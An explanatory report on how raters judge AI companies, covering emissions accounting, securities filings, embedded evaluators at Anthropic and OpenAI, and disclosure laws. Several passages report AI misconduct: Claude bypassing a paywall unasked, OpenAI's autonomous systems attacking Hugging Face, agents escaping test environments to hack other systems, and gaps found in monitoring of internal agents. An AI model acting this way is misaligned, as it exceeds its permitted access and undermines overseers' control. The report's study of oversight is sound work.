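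For 2026 S&P Global made Sustainable Artificial Intelligence a criterion for every industry. Anthesis' *Proposed Changes to the 2026 S&P Global Corporate Sustainability Assessment* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the draft assessment, says that an AI policy would have to be public and endorsed by the board or senior executives. Companies would also be asked whether a third party has verified their system for managing AI. Another proposed question would give extra credit for publishing figures on AI investments, the revenue and savings they produced, and their return. Those figures may help an investor judge whether AI is paying off, but the question would reward disclosures that have little connection to responsible conduct.

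A high score on a new AI question from S&P Global may mean only that the company supplied the information. *How an engaged, transparent approach provides a higher quality view* (2026) explains that S&P Global scores answers to a new question on disclosure at first, and on performance only once reporting has matured.

| Rater | What the score is meant to measure | How AI enters | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
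| MSCI | Management of financially relevant risks | Through existing issues such as privacy | Company disclosures and controversies |
| Sustainalytics | Risk to the company's economic value | Through existing issues such as privacy and cybersecurity | Policies, programmes, performance figures and controversies |
| S&P Global | Sustainability performance, including effects on society | Through a separate criterion from 2026 | A questionnaire and public information |

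The Thomson Reuters Foundation's AI Company Data Initiative is also for investors, but is mainly useful for judging companies that use AI. The foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) has case studies of companies including the chemical company BASF, the bank Banco Bradesco and the cement maker Cementos Argos. It also gives investors a checklist for questioning companies and principles for voting at shareholder meetings. A pension fund could use it to ask a bank who oversees its AI, but it would be little help in comparing OpenAI with Google.

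### Why a company's total does not show what a model costs

Sustainability reports usually give electricity use and emissions for a whole company or, at best, for all its data centres. Anyone estimating AI's share has to decide what counts as AI and how to divide equipment that several services use.

Suppose a company's data centres use 1,000 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in a year. Servers with AI chips use 300 GWh, other servers use 500 GWh, and cooling, networking and power losses account for the remaining 200 GWh. The company could report 300 GWh for AI. If it also divided the remaining 200 GWh in proportion to what the servers use, AI's share would be three-eighths, or 75 GWh, bringing its total to 375 GWh. But suppose a third of the AI servers' work is ranking search results and choosing advertisements. If the company counts that work under search and advertising, AI's total is 250 GWh, made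 up of 200 GWh for the servers and 50 GWh for a quarter of the cooling, networking and power losses.

The company then has to calculate emissions. Under location-based reporting, it uses the average emissions of the grid where each data centre is. Under market-based reporting, it uses the emissions of the energy it has contracted to buy, including renewable energy certificates. Each certificate represents one megawatt-hour that a renewable source has supplied to a grid. In this example, the local grid emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and the company has certificates for 90% of its electricity. Under market-based reporting, it counts that 90% as zero and the rest at the local rate.

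| What the company counts as AI | Electricity | Location-based emissions | Market-based emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers only | 300 GWh | 120,000 tonnes | 12,000 tonnes |
| AI servers and their share of overheads | 375 GWh | 150,000 tonnes | 15,000 tonnes |
| The same, without search and advertising | 250 GWh | 100,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |

The same machines can therefore account for 10,000 or 150,000 tonnes, and a company could defend either figure. Neither figure shows how many of those tonnes came from a particular model, because the AI servers might have trained several models, run abandoned experiments and answered customers' requests in the same year.

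Market-based reporting has the advantage of crediting a company that pays for a new wind farm, which adds clean power. The location-based figure gives no direct credit for this. But buying certificates from a wind farm that would have operated anyway may change nothing. Felleca and colleagues also warn about annual matching, in which a company compares its total electricity use for the year with renewable generation over the same year. A data centre can then run on gas-fired power every night and offset it on paper with midday solar power. The researchers recommend that companies publish both the market-based and location-based figures. A rater who receives only the market-based figure should not use it to judge how much a data centre adds to emissions where it operates.

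Meta's model card for Llama 4 puts the emissions from training at 1,999 tonnes by the location-based method and zero by the market-based method. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that training had used 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and emitted 2 to 300 tonnes. The upper electricity figure is only a third higher than the lower one, while the upper emissions figure is 150 times the lower, so almost all the uncertainty about emissions must concern where the electricity came from or how to count its emissions. Wan and colleagues note that AI21 no longer disclosed these figures in 2025.

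AI21 was typical. In 2025 FMTI found that ten of the 13 companies it assessed disclosed none of the key environmental information about their flagship models, such as energy use, carbon emissions or water use. The ten included Google and Amazon, although both publish long sustainability reports.

They also included Google and Mistral, although both had published figures about their AI by then. Google's August 2025 study measured the median text prompt in its Gemini apps. Mistral's July 2025 study covered the whole life cycle of Mistral Large 2, released a year earlier. In a June 2025 blog post, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave figures for an average ChatGPT query but did not explain how the company had calculated them.

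| Company | What the figure covers | Electricity | Emissions | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 watt-hours | 0.03 grams | 0.26 millilitres |
| Mistral | One response of 400 tokens | Not given | 1.14 grams | 45 millilitres |
| OpenAI | Average ChatGPT query | 0.34 watt-hours | Not given | About 0.32 millilitres |

Mistral's emissions figure is 38 times Google's, but the two are not directly comparable. Google used market-based emissions and counted the water its data centres consume directly, whereas Mistral's life-cycle study had a wider scope. Only Mistral specified the length of the response.

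Google's figure is also a median, so multiplying it by the number of prompts would not give total electricity use. The result would probably be too low, because some prompts, such as requests to analyse long documents, may use far more electricity than the median. To estimate the total, a rater would need the average per prompt and the number of prompts.

Mistral came closest to giving a total. It estimated that training the model and running it for 18 months had emitted 20,400 tonnes and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water. The emissions figure combines training with use, so it isn't directly comparable with Meta's 1,999 tonnes for training alone.

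FMTI's computing indicators cover the resources used to build a model, so Google's figure for using one does not satisfy them. This applies the rules fairly, but a reader who saw only the score would not know that Google had published anything. These figures also go out of date quickly. Google reported that the electricity used for a median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, so its 2025 figure may be a poor guide to the models it runs in December 2026.

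### What securities filings add

Companies listed in the United States must file audited accounts, a description of the main risks to their business, and information about their directors, large shareholders and significant lawsuits. Senior executives certify the annual report. Investors can sue if a filing misleads them about something material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. A false statement in a filing can therefore cost a company much more than a vague promise in a safety framework.

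However, the law protects investors, and a fact can matter greatly to the public without being material to investors. An unsafe product that harms several hundred people may have no visible effect on the profits of a company as large as Alphabet. A rater should not treat the absence of problems in a filing as evidence that nothing went wrong.

Felleca and colleagues cite a study of US annual reports in which the share disclosing AI risks rose from about 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. A warning that AI might cause harm does not mean that it has, and companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves in court. But a company takes a legal risk if it presents a problem as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2021 a US appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet for warning of privacy risks in general terms. The investors said that Alphabet already knew a flaw had exposed users' data.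 A rater can look for similar omissions by comparing the risks that a company calls possible with the incidents in its system cards.

Private companies generally don't have to file these documents, and in 2025 eight of the 13 developers in FMTI were private, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. Raters knew less about the finances and ownership of these companies than about those of Meta or Amazon. Ranking Digital Rights found a similar gap between private and listed social media companies. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance, X and ByteDance, the two private companies in the index, scored about as well as the others on privacy and freedom of expression but lower on openness about governance. X's decline followed its delisting, but it also had a new owner with different priorities, so the loss of filing duties cannot explain all of the decline.

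Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026. Fortune reported that the filing gives public shareholders almost no control. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. A corporate governance rater could credit Anthropic for letting people without a direct financial stake choose most of the board, while recording how much else the founders control.

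An October filing also contained figures on how Anthropic uses its own models. Infobae reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that daily code output per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. These figures are useful evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research, but METR's much lower estimate of the overall speed-up suggests that more code does not mean proportionally more progress.

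A further filing, on November 2, reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. They help a rater see how expensive slowing down could be for Anthropic, but they don't show how the company would weigh safety against growth.

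The Future of Life Institute's summer grades predate these filings. If a later edition uses the filings, its reviewers will have evidence about Anthropic that they lack for competitors that are still private. They could keep the comparison fair by asking those competitors for the same information about ownership, voting control and spending commitments.

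## How can a rater find out whether company documents are accurate?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) assumes that companies' official reports are truthful, but a rater can find errors and omissions in them by comparing executives' statements with their companies' conduct, reading what journalists and employees report, and looking up how released models perform in other people's tests. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work on their premises. Some governments now penalise companies for false statements about the risks of their models.

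| Check | What it can verify | Who controls access | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements against conduct | Whether a company acts as its leaders said it would | Nobody, once both are public | Private lobbying; customers' use of the models |
| Journalism and staff reports | Undisclosed practices and incidents | Sources, editors and courts; companies can restrict what staff say | Whatever nobody reveals |
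| Outside benchmarks | How a released model answers set questions | Anyone who can use the model | Unreleased models; company procedures |
| Embedded assessors | Claims about training, internal use and monitoring | The company | Redacted evidence |
| Disclosure laws | Whether required documents exist and, for an authority, whether they are true | Legislators and regulators | Reports that go only to authorities |

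### Comparing public statements with conduct

Two of FLI's indicators deal directly with what companies say in public. One covers whether a company's leaders acknowledge catastrophic risks and discuss them with outside audiences. The other covers the company's part in shaping AI safety laws through public statements, consultations, testimony and coalitions. FLI's staff collect recordings and transcripts of interviews and testimony, and enter the evidence for both indicators in the grading sheet for Information Sharing. A company could do well on the first indicator and badly on the second if its chief executive warns of disaster at conferences while its lobbyists oppose a safety bill.

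In the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI gave reassuring public messages that did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

A company's position on a named bill is fairly good evidence because it has a date and a text. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) credited Anthropic with supporting California's SB 53, and told OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state laws on AI safety. In July 2026 it told the same two companies to align their policy positions with their safety commitments. But a company may oppose a bill because it is poorly drafted, or support one because it will cost competitors more. Lobbying therefore shows what law a company wants, and only indirectly how careful it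 is. FLI also campaigns on AI policy, so this indicator partly measures how far a company agrees with FLI. Private meetings with legislators rarely leave a record that a rater can use.

Anthropic's military work shows how a rater can trace a commitment from what a company said to what it did and then to how it explained its actions. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept two limits, on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of its model, Anthropic refused and lost the contract. Because keeping the limits was expensive, the refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic took them seriously.

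Later, interviewers pressed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the company's possible role in a US strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei admitted he didn't know how the military had used the system, but said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. This fits the wording of the limit, which covers weapons that act without human control. But if Anthropic doesn't know how the military used its model, its claim that a human made the final decision presumably depends on the military's word or on general practice.

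A rater can credit Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's demand and still record the company's compliance with its own limits as unverified. One FLI reviewer praised Anthropic's "good hard red lines", while the panel criticised its "questionable military engagements". Anthropic's B- was the highest grade in the Current Harms domain, but the published remarks don't show how much the military work lowered it.

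Some statements are too conditional to check. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced models, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support. But each call would take effect only if several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on the same verifiable terms. The proposals don't define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. No company can break such a commitment until the others have agreed to it, so a rater has little reason to give credit for it.

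### Journalism, leaks and employees

Raters get much of their evidence about harm from news reports and court records. xAI received an F in Current Harms, and reviewers cited reports that Grok had produced sexual abuse imagery of children and fake nude pictures of real people. xAI had not answered FLI's survey, and a company has little reason to disclose such output in a system card.

These reports vary in strength. FLI's reviewers cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, and a lawsuit in which the family of Adam Raine alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. A jury hears both sides before reaching a finding, but a complaint gives only one side's account, so a rater should give the finding more weight. Sometimes a company confirms a report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to an account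 of an Axios story that Claude bypassed a paywall, without being asked to, to obtain vote counts from Georgia during an internal Anthropic project. Anthropic confirmed the incident, so a rater can treat it as established, but there is still only the company's word that Claude reached no individual voter records.

FLI has separate whistleblowing indicators for the openness of a company's policy, the quality of that policy and the company's record. Only the record depends mainly on outside evidence, and it changed the reviewers' view of several companies. The reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with policy. Besides Meta's non-disparagement agreement, they cited retaliation complaints at Google DeepMind, OpenAI's alleged firing of Ryan Beiermeister, and Alibaba's retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault.

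This evidence favors companies that journalists seldom cover. Reporters have many more sources at OpenAI than at Z.ai. Some employees would lose money or their jobs by talking, and those who do talk may have grievances or know only part of what happened. A rater can guard against this by looking for a document or a second source and asking the company for its account.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 makes its staff harder to use as a source. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, the outside evaluator, was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was the manner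 of those communications. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

A rater cannot tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI may have enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule, since a company that lets evaluators in still has to control what they learn. But other employees have now seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute that involved an outside evaluator. The dismissed researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If so, a lack of complaints from OpenAI's staff after October is weaker evidence of good conduct than it would have been before. A rater could reasonably list the dismissals as disputed under the company's whistleblowing record, and look for further evidence before lowering a grade much.

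The law protects only some of these conversations. California's SB 53 forbids AI developers from punishing employees responsible for managing severe risks for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't give the same protection to employees who speak to journalists, raters or visiting evaluators.

### What outside benchmarks can check

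Anyone with access to a released model can test it without the developer's permission. Four of FLI's nine indicators for Current Harms use such tests. Stanford's HELM Safety covers areas such as fairness and resistance to harmful behavior, and its AIR benchmark tests models against categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. TrustLLM covers several aspects of trustworthiness. The Center for AI Safety's tests include honesty under pressure and whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a reviewer weighed the nine indicators equally, these four would account for about 7% of a company's overall grade.

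The main advantage of benchmarks is that they don't require a company to publish anything. Alibaba Cloud received an F in Risk Assessment, where the evidence comes largely from the company, but a C- in Current Harms, where reviewers called its benchmark performance "stronger than expected". DeepSeek and Mistral did much worse on the benchmarks. A rater who relied on company documents alone would have had trouble telling the three apart.

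Benchmarks can also test specific claims. If a company says that its model refuses nearly all requests for help with fraud, another laboratory can write its own requests and count the refusals. The laboratory should record the test date and model version, because a company can change a model's safeguards after release. The test may not cover the company's most capable system. For example, a public test of Claude Fable doesn't show what a vetted customer can do with Claude Mythos.

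Good scores don't establish that a product is safe in use. A model can refuse the harmful questions in a test and still encourage a vulnerable person's delusions over weeks of conversation. One FLI reviewer described passing such tests as "basic functionality", and other reviewers pointed out that companies with strong scores had also caused serious harm. FLI recommends treating benchmark results as a minimum.

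Outsiders also do much less independent testing for dangerous capabilities than for everyday safety. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations by METR between March 2023 and September 2026. METR did only three without the developer's involvement, all on Chinese models from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen family. Those models had public weights, so METR didn't need the companies' help. METR did the other 12, all on OpenAI and Anthropic models, in partnership with the developers.

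### Assessors inside the companies

Testing a finished model also cannot show what it did during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It argues that a test of the final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier. It adds that some of the gravest risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it does this kind of work, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it, since an outsider with access only to the released product can't find a gap in internal monitoring.

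After the attack, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Anthropic made a similar promise and announced in October that it had begun giving a team from METR such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six company equipment and workspace. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it wants evaluators to examine the information and report their conclusions. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' reports.

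#### METR at Anthropic

The first large result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staff worked inside the company from mid-August to late October, for combined hours equal to about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

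*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic issued in August, which METR could read in both its public and private versions. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

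Anthropic's central estimate was below two, so the public sentence wasn't false, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. A rater using the public report would have recorded a firm statement that the company was below a threshold, when the private report supported only a tentative one. A benchmark or news report probably wouldn't have revealed the difference.

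However, readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists measures of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the hidden items.

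Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a serious argument for a company that says it wants to avoid a race. But it would justify hiding almost any good measure of how AI speeds up research, which is the information the public most needs to judge this risk.

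Anthropic also controlled what METR could examine. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. This leaves any public claim by Anthropic about that division unchecked, but it doesn't show that the answer was embarrassing, because METR had not reached any conclusion.

METR's independence has limits too. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Yet in a May review, METR (2026) judged that one section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, that a staff survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and framing. METR's later *Updated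 Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on five passages redacted from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its arrangements on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a separate subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms of each organization's agreement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms for Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire.

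| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up the company's research | Eleven weeks; internal data and about 15 interviews | No veto; Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
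| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitors is also planned | Versions of the model from during training, with records of its behavior | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected tests | One report, limited to released models; OpenAI can request redactions |
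| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Models' internal workings | Findings as the work proceeds, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's assessors face much tighter rules on interviews than an employee would. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts them, they have to involve the company before any substantive conversation. They also can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If an engineer told them that a monitor had been switched off for a week, but OpenAI declined to confirm this and the records were unclear, they could report only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited their conclusions.

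The rule has a legitimate purpose, because employees can be mistaken and an assessor shouldn't print rumors. But it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that might contradict its documents. Employees may also be reluctant, after the October dismissals, to approach an assessor when the company will hear about it.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it has agreed not to publish any results about such models. Its unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee may learn about a problem with an unreleased model while raters do not. Transluce will, however, report which requests for access OpenAI refused and describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other assessors did the same, raters could compare the terms of access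 at different companies without relying on phrases like "employee-like".

Goodfire's work is the least like an audit, since its main audience is OpenAI's own research staff. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work, and he passes on a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a rater should treat Goodfire's findings as research help to OpenAI unless Goodfire publishes conclusions that OpenAI would have preferred to avoid.

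A rater can also check Altman's September promise against these arrangements. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment. OpenAI says the pilot fulfils its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors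 or evaluators. That may well be true, because companies pledged less in the accord than Altman promised. A rater should therefore record Altman's promise as unfulfilled so far, and record compliance with the accord separately.

Even after testers find a fault, outsiders may have to take the company's word that it has fixed it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in the version in use up to July 21. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

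None of the ratings' current editions uses these embedded assessors' reports. FLI stopped collecting evidence in June, two months before METR began its work on acceleration. The Foundation Model Transparency Index last appeared in December 2025, and SaferAI reads only safety frameworks. FLI's next edition could be the first to use METR's report. METR's May review of Anthropic's risk report was public before FLI stopped collecting evidence, but FLI's reviewers still noted that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". They evidently wanted more than a review of one section, which is a defensible standard.

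### What the law requires companies to disclose

A rater can ask a company for a document, and an assessor can negotiate to see it, but only a government can punish the company for withholding it or lying in it. The table compares the rules in California, New York and the European Union. In the table, "framework" means a safety framework.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act and code of practice |
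|---|---|---|---|
| For the public | Framework; a report on each new frontier model | Framework and model reports, similar to California's | Summary of training data; summaries of the framework and model reports where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| For authorities only | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Incident reports | Full framework and model reports; incident reports |
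| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Fines possible since August 2, 2026 |

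Illinois also has a law, SB 315, which the Future of Life Institute listed in July among state laws already in force or due to take effect. Its terms and start date may differ from those of California's law, so a rater should check them.

California's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must publish its framework and comply with it. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification. SaferAI couldn't find clear reasons for some changes xAI and Google DeepMind made in 2025. A rater looking at a change made now should at least find a stated reason. In its report on a new model, the company must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part.

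The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition excludes many subjects in the ratings, such as privacy, electricity use and everyday harm to users.

Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. So a rater can see that something is missing, and the state could later obtain it. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. The office is due to publish anonymised annual summaries of incidents from 2027. These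 may show whether incidents are common in the industry, but they won't help a rater compare Anthropic with OpenAI.

The law's ban on false statements matters most for a rater who has to assume that companies are truthful. A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models, how it manages those risks, or whether it complies with its framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty for a false statement or for a developer's failure to follow its framework.

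The fine is small for the largest companies. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. An investigation that produced internal records would probably worry a company more. The ban also works only on statements specific enough to be proved false. An investigator can check records to see whether a test score was below a company's stated threshold, as the company claimed, but a claim to have "appropriate" safeguards is very hard to disprove. Specific claims therefore carry some legal risk for the company, which is another reason for raters to give them more credit.

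New York's law will follow much the same pattern, but with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Companies can also face penalties under the law for false statements. Because the law doesn't take effect until January 2027, a missing New York filing in December 2026 is not evidence about a company's conduct.

The European Union's rules give authorities more information than they give the public. The code of practice is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties bind a company whether or not it signs. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office their full framework and a detailed report on each model that poses systemic risks. They have to publish only summaries, and only when these are necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information.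 A rater might therefore see only a thin summary of a thorough report. The code itself carries no fines, but the Commission can fine a company for failing to meet its duties under the AI Act, or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request.

The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the law doesn't cover such testing because it exempts research. If the investigations go ahead, the Commission will be able to demand records that no rater can request, and any findings it publishes could show whether the companies described the incidents accurately.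 But companies that have been less open about similar incidents may decide that it is safer not to disclose them.

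## How should a rater score what no document shows?

Regulators and embedded assessors can see records that raters can't, but a rater still has to enter something for every indicator before an edition is published. Suppose an indicator covers whether a company rehearses its response to a serious AI incident, and the rater finds nothing. The company may never have held a rehearsal, may hold them regularly but keep the results secret, or may have described one on a web page that the rater missed. Some indicators may not apply at all, such as what a company paid for licensed training data when it licensed none.

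If a rater enters 0 when no document shows a practice, the score could mean that the company does nothing, that it keeps the practice secret, or that the rater missed the page. The zero measures the company's conduct only in the first case. In the second it measures openness, and in the third it is the rater's mistake. A question that doesn't apply should be left out of the calculation. Otherwise, a company that licenses no data would lose points for not paying for it.

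Sometimes the subject of an indicator rules out one of these explanations. Training a model always uses some electricity, so a missing figure can't mean there was nothing to report, though the company may not have measured it. But a company that doesn't mention an internal audit team may not have one.

### Three scores from the same evidence

Mushkani (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, presents the AI Pluralism Index, which is designed to keep unknown answers separate from bad ones. The index measures how far the people affected by AI can influence its objectives, data, safeguards and use. It has four equally weighted parts, on participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability. Scorers give each indicator a value from 0 to 1 or mark it unknown. If a part has n indicators, the scorers have evidence on k of them, and the scores for those k add up to T, then:

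Lower bound = T ÷ n

Known-only score = T ÷ k

Upper bound = (T + n − k) ÷ n

Coverage = k ÷ n

The lower bound counts each unknown as 0, the upper bound counts it as 1, and the known-only score leaves it out. The company's overall scores are the averages of its scores on the four parts.

Suppose two invented companies are rated on the same ten indicators. Company A has documents for four of them and averages 0.9 on those four. Company B has documents for nine and averages 0.6 on those nine.

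| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 40% | 90% |
| Lower bound | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Known-only score | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Upper bound | 0.96 | 0.64 |

A leads comfortably on the known-only score, but B leads on the lower bound. Which company is better depends mostly on A's true scores on the six indicators where it has published nothing. If those scores average more than about 0.47, A is better whatever B's one unknown score is. If they average less than 0.30, B is better.

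Comparing the companies by their known-only scores means assuming that A does as well on the hidden indicators as on the published ones. That would be reasonable if documents went missing at random, but companies choose what to publish and usually prefer good news. Mushkani also calls the known-only score a midpoint, which could mislead readers because the midpoint of A's range is 0.66, well below its known-only score of 0.90.

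A buyer choosing an AI supplier should generally use the lower bound, because it gives credit only for what the buyer can inspect. Mushkani recommends the lower bound for procurement and safety-critical uses, together with minimum levels for each part of the index and for coverage. A hospital that required a lower bound of at least 0.5 would accept B and either reject A or ask it for more documents.

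A regulator can use coverage to decide whom to audit. Mushkani suggests concentrating on companies with both low scores and low coverage. A fits that description if the regulator judges it by its lower bound instead of its 0.90.

Mushkani recommends the known-only score for researchers who compare companies or follow them over time, with the full range and the coverage reported beside it. Without the range and coverage, a reader could easily take A's 0.90 as a finding about ten indicators when it is based on four.

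The ranges matter even more in the index's pilot, where median coverage was only about 18%. OpenAI came first with a known-only score of 0.32 and coverage of about 40%, followed by Anthropic with 0.20 and about 28%. If each company's coverage was the same in all four parts, OpenAI's range runs from 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's from 0.06 to 0.78. Those ranges overlap almost completely, so a reader can't tell from the pilot which company does better.

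### When an unknown becomes a known zero

The formulas work only if scorers can tell an unknown from a zero, and the index's rubric makes this difficult. On yes/no indicators, an unknown counts as missing. On graded indicators, however, the rubric defines 0 as "No verifiable artifact", so any search that finds nothing fits the definition of 0.

Suppose all ten indicators in the example are graded and the scorers follow the rubric literally. A's six unknowns become known zeros. Its coverage rises to 100%, and its lower bound, known-only score and upper bound all become 0.36. Readers would see a precise score and could not tell that the scorers had found documents for only four indicators.

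The rules on participation blur the same distinction, though to a lesser extent. An advisory body earns half credit if its members come from a single country or region, or if the company doesn't disclose where they come from.

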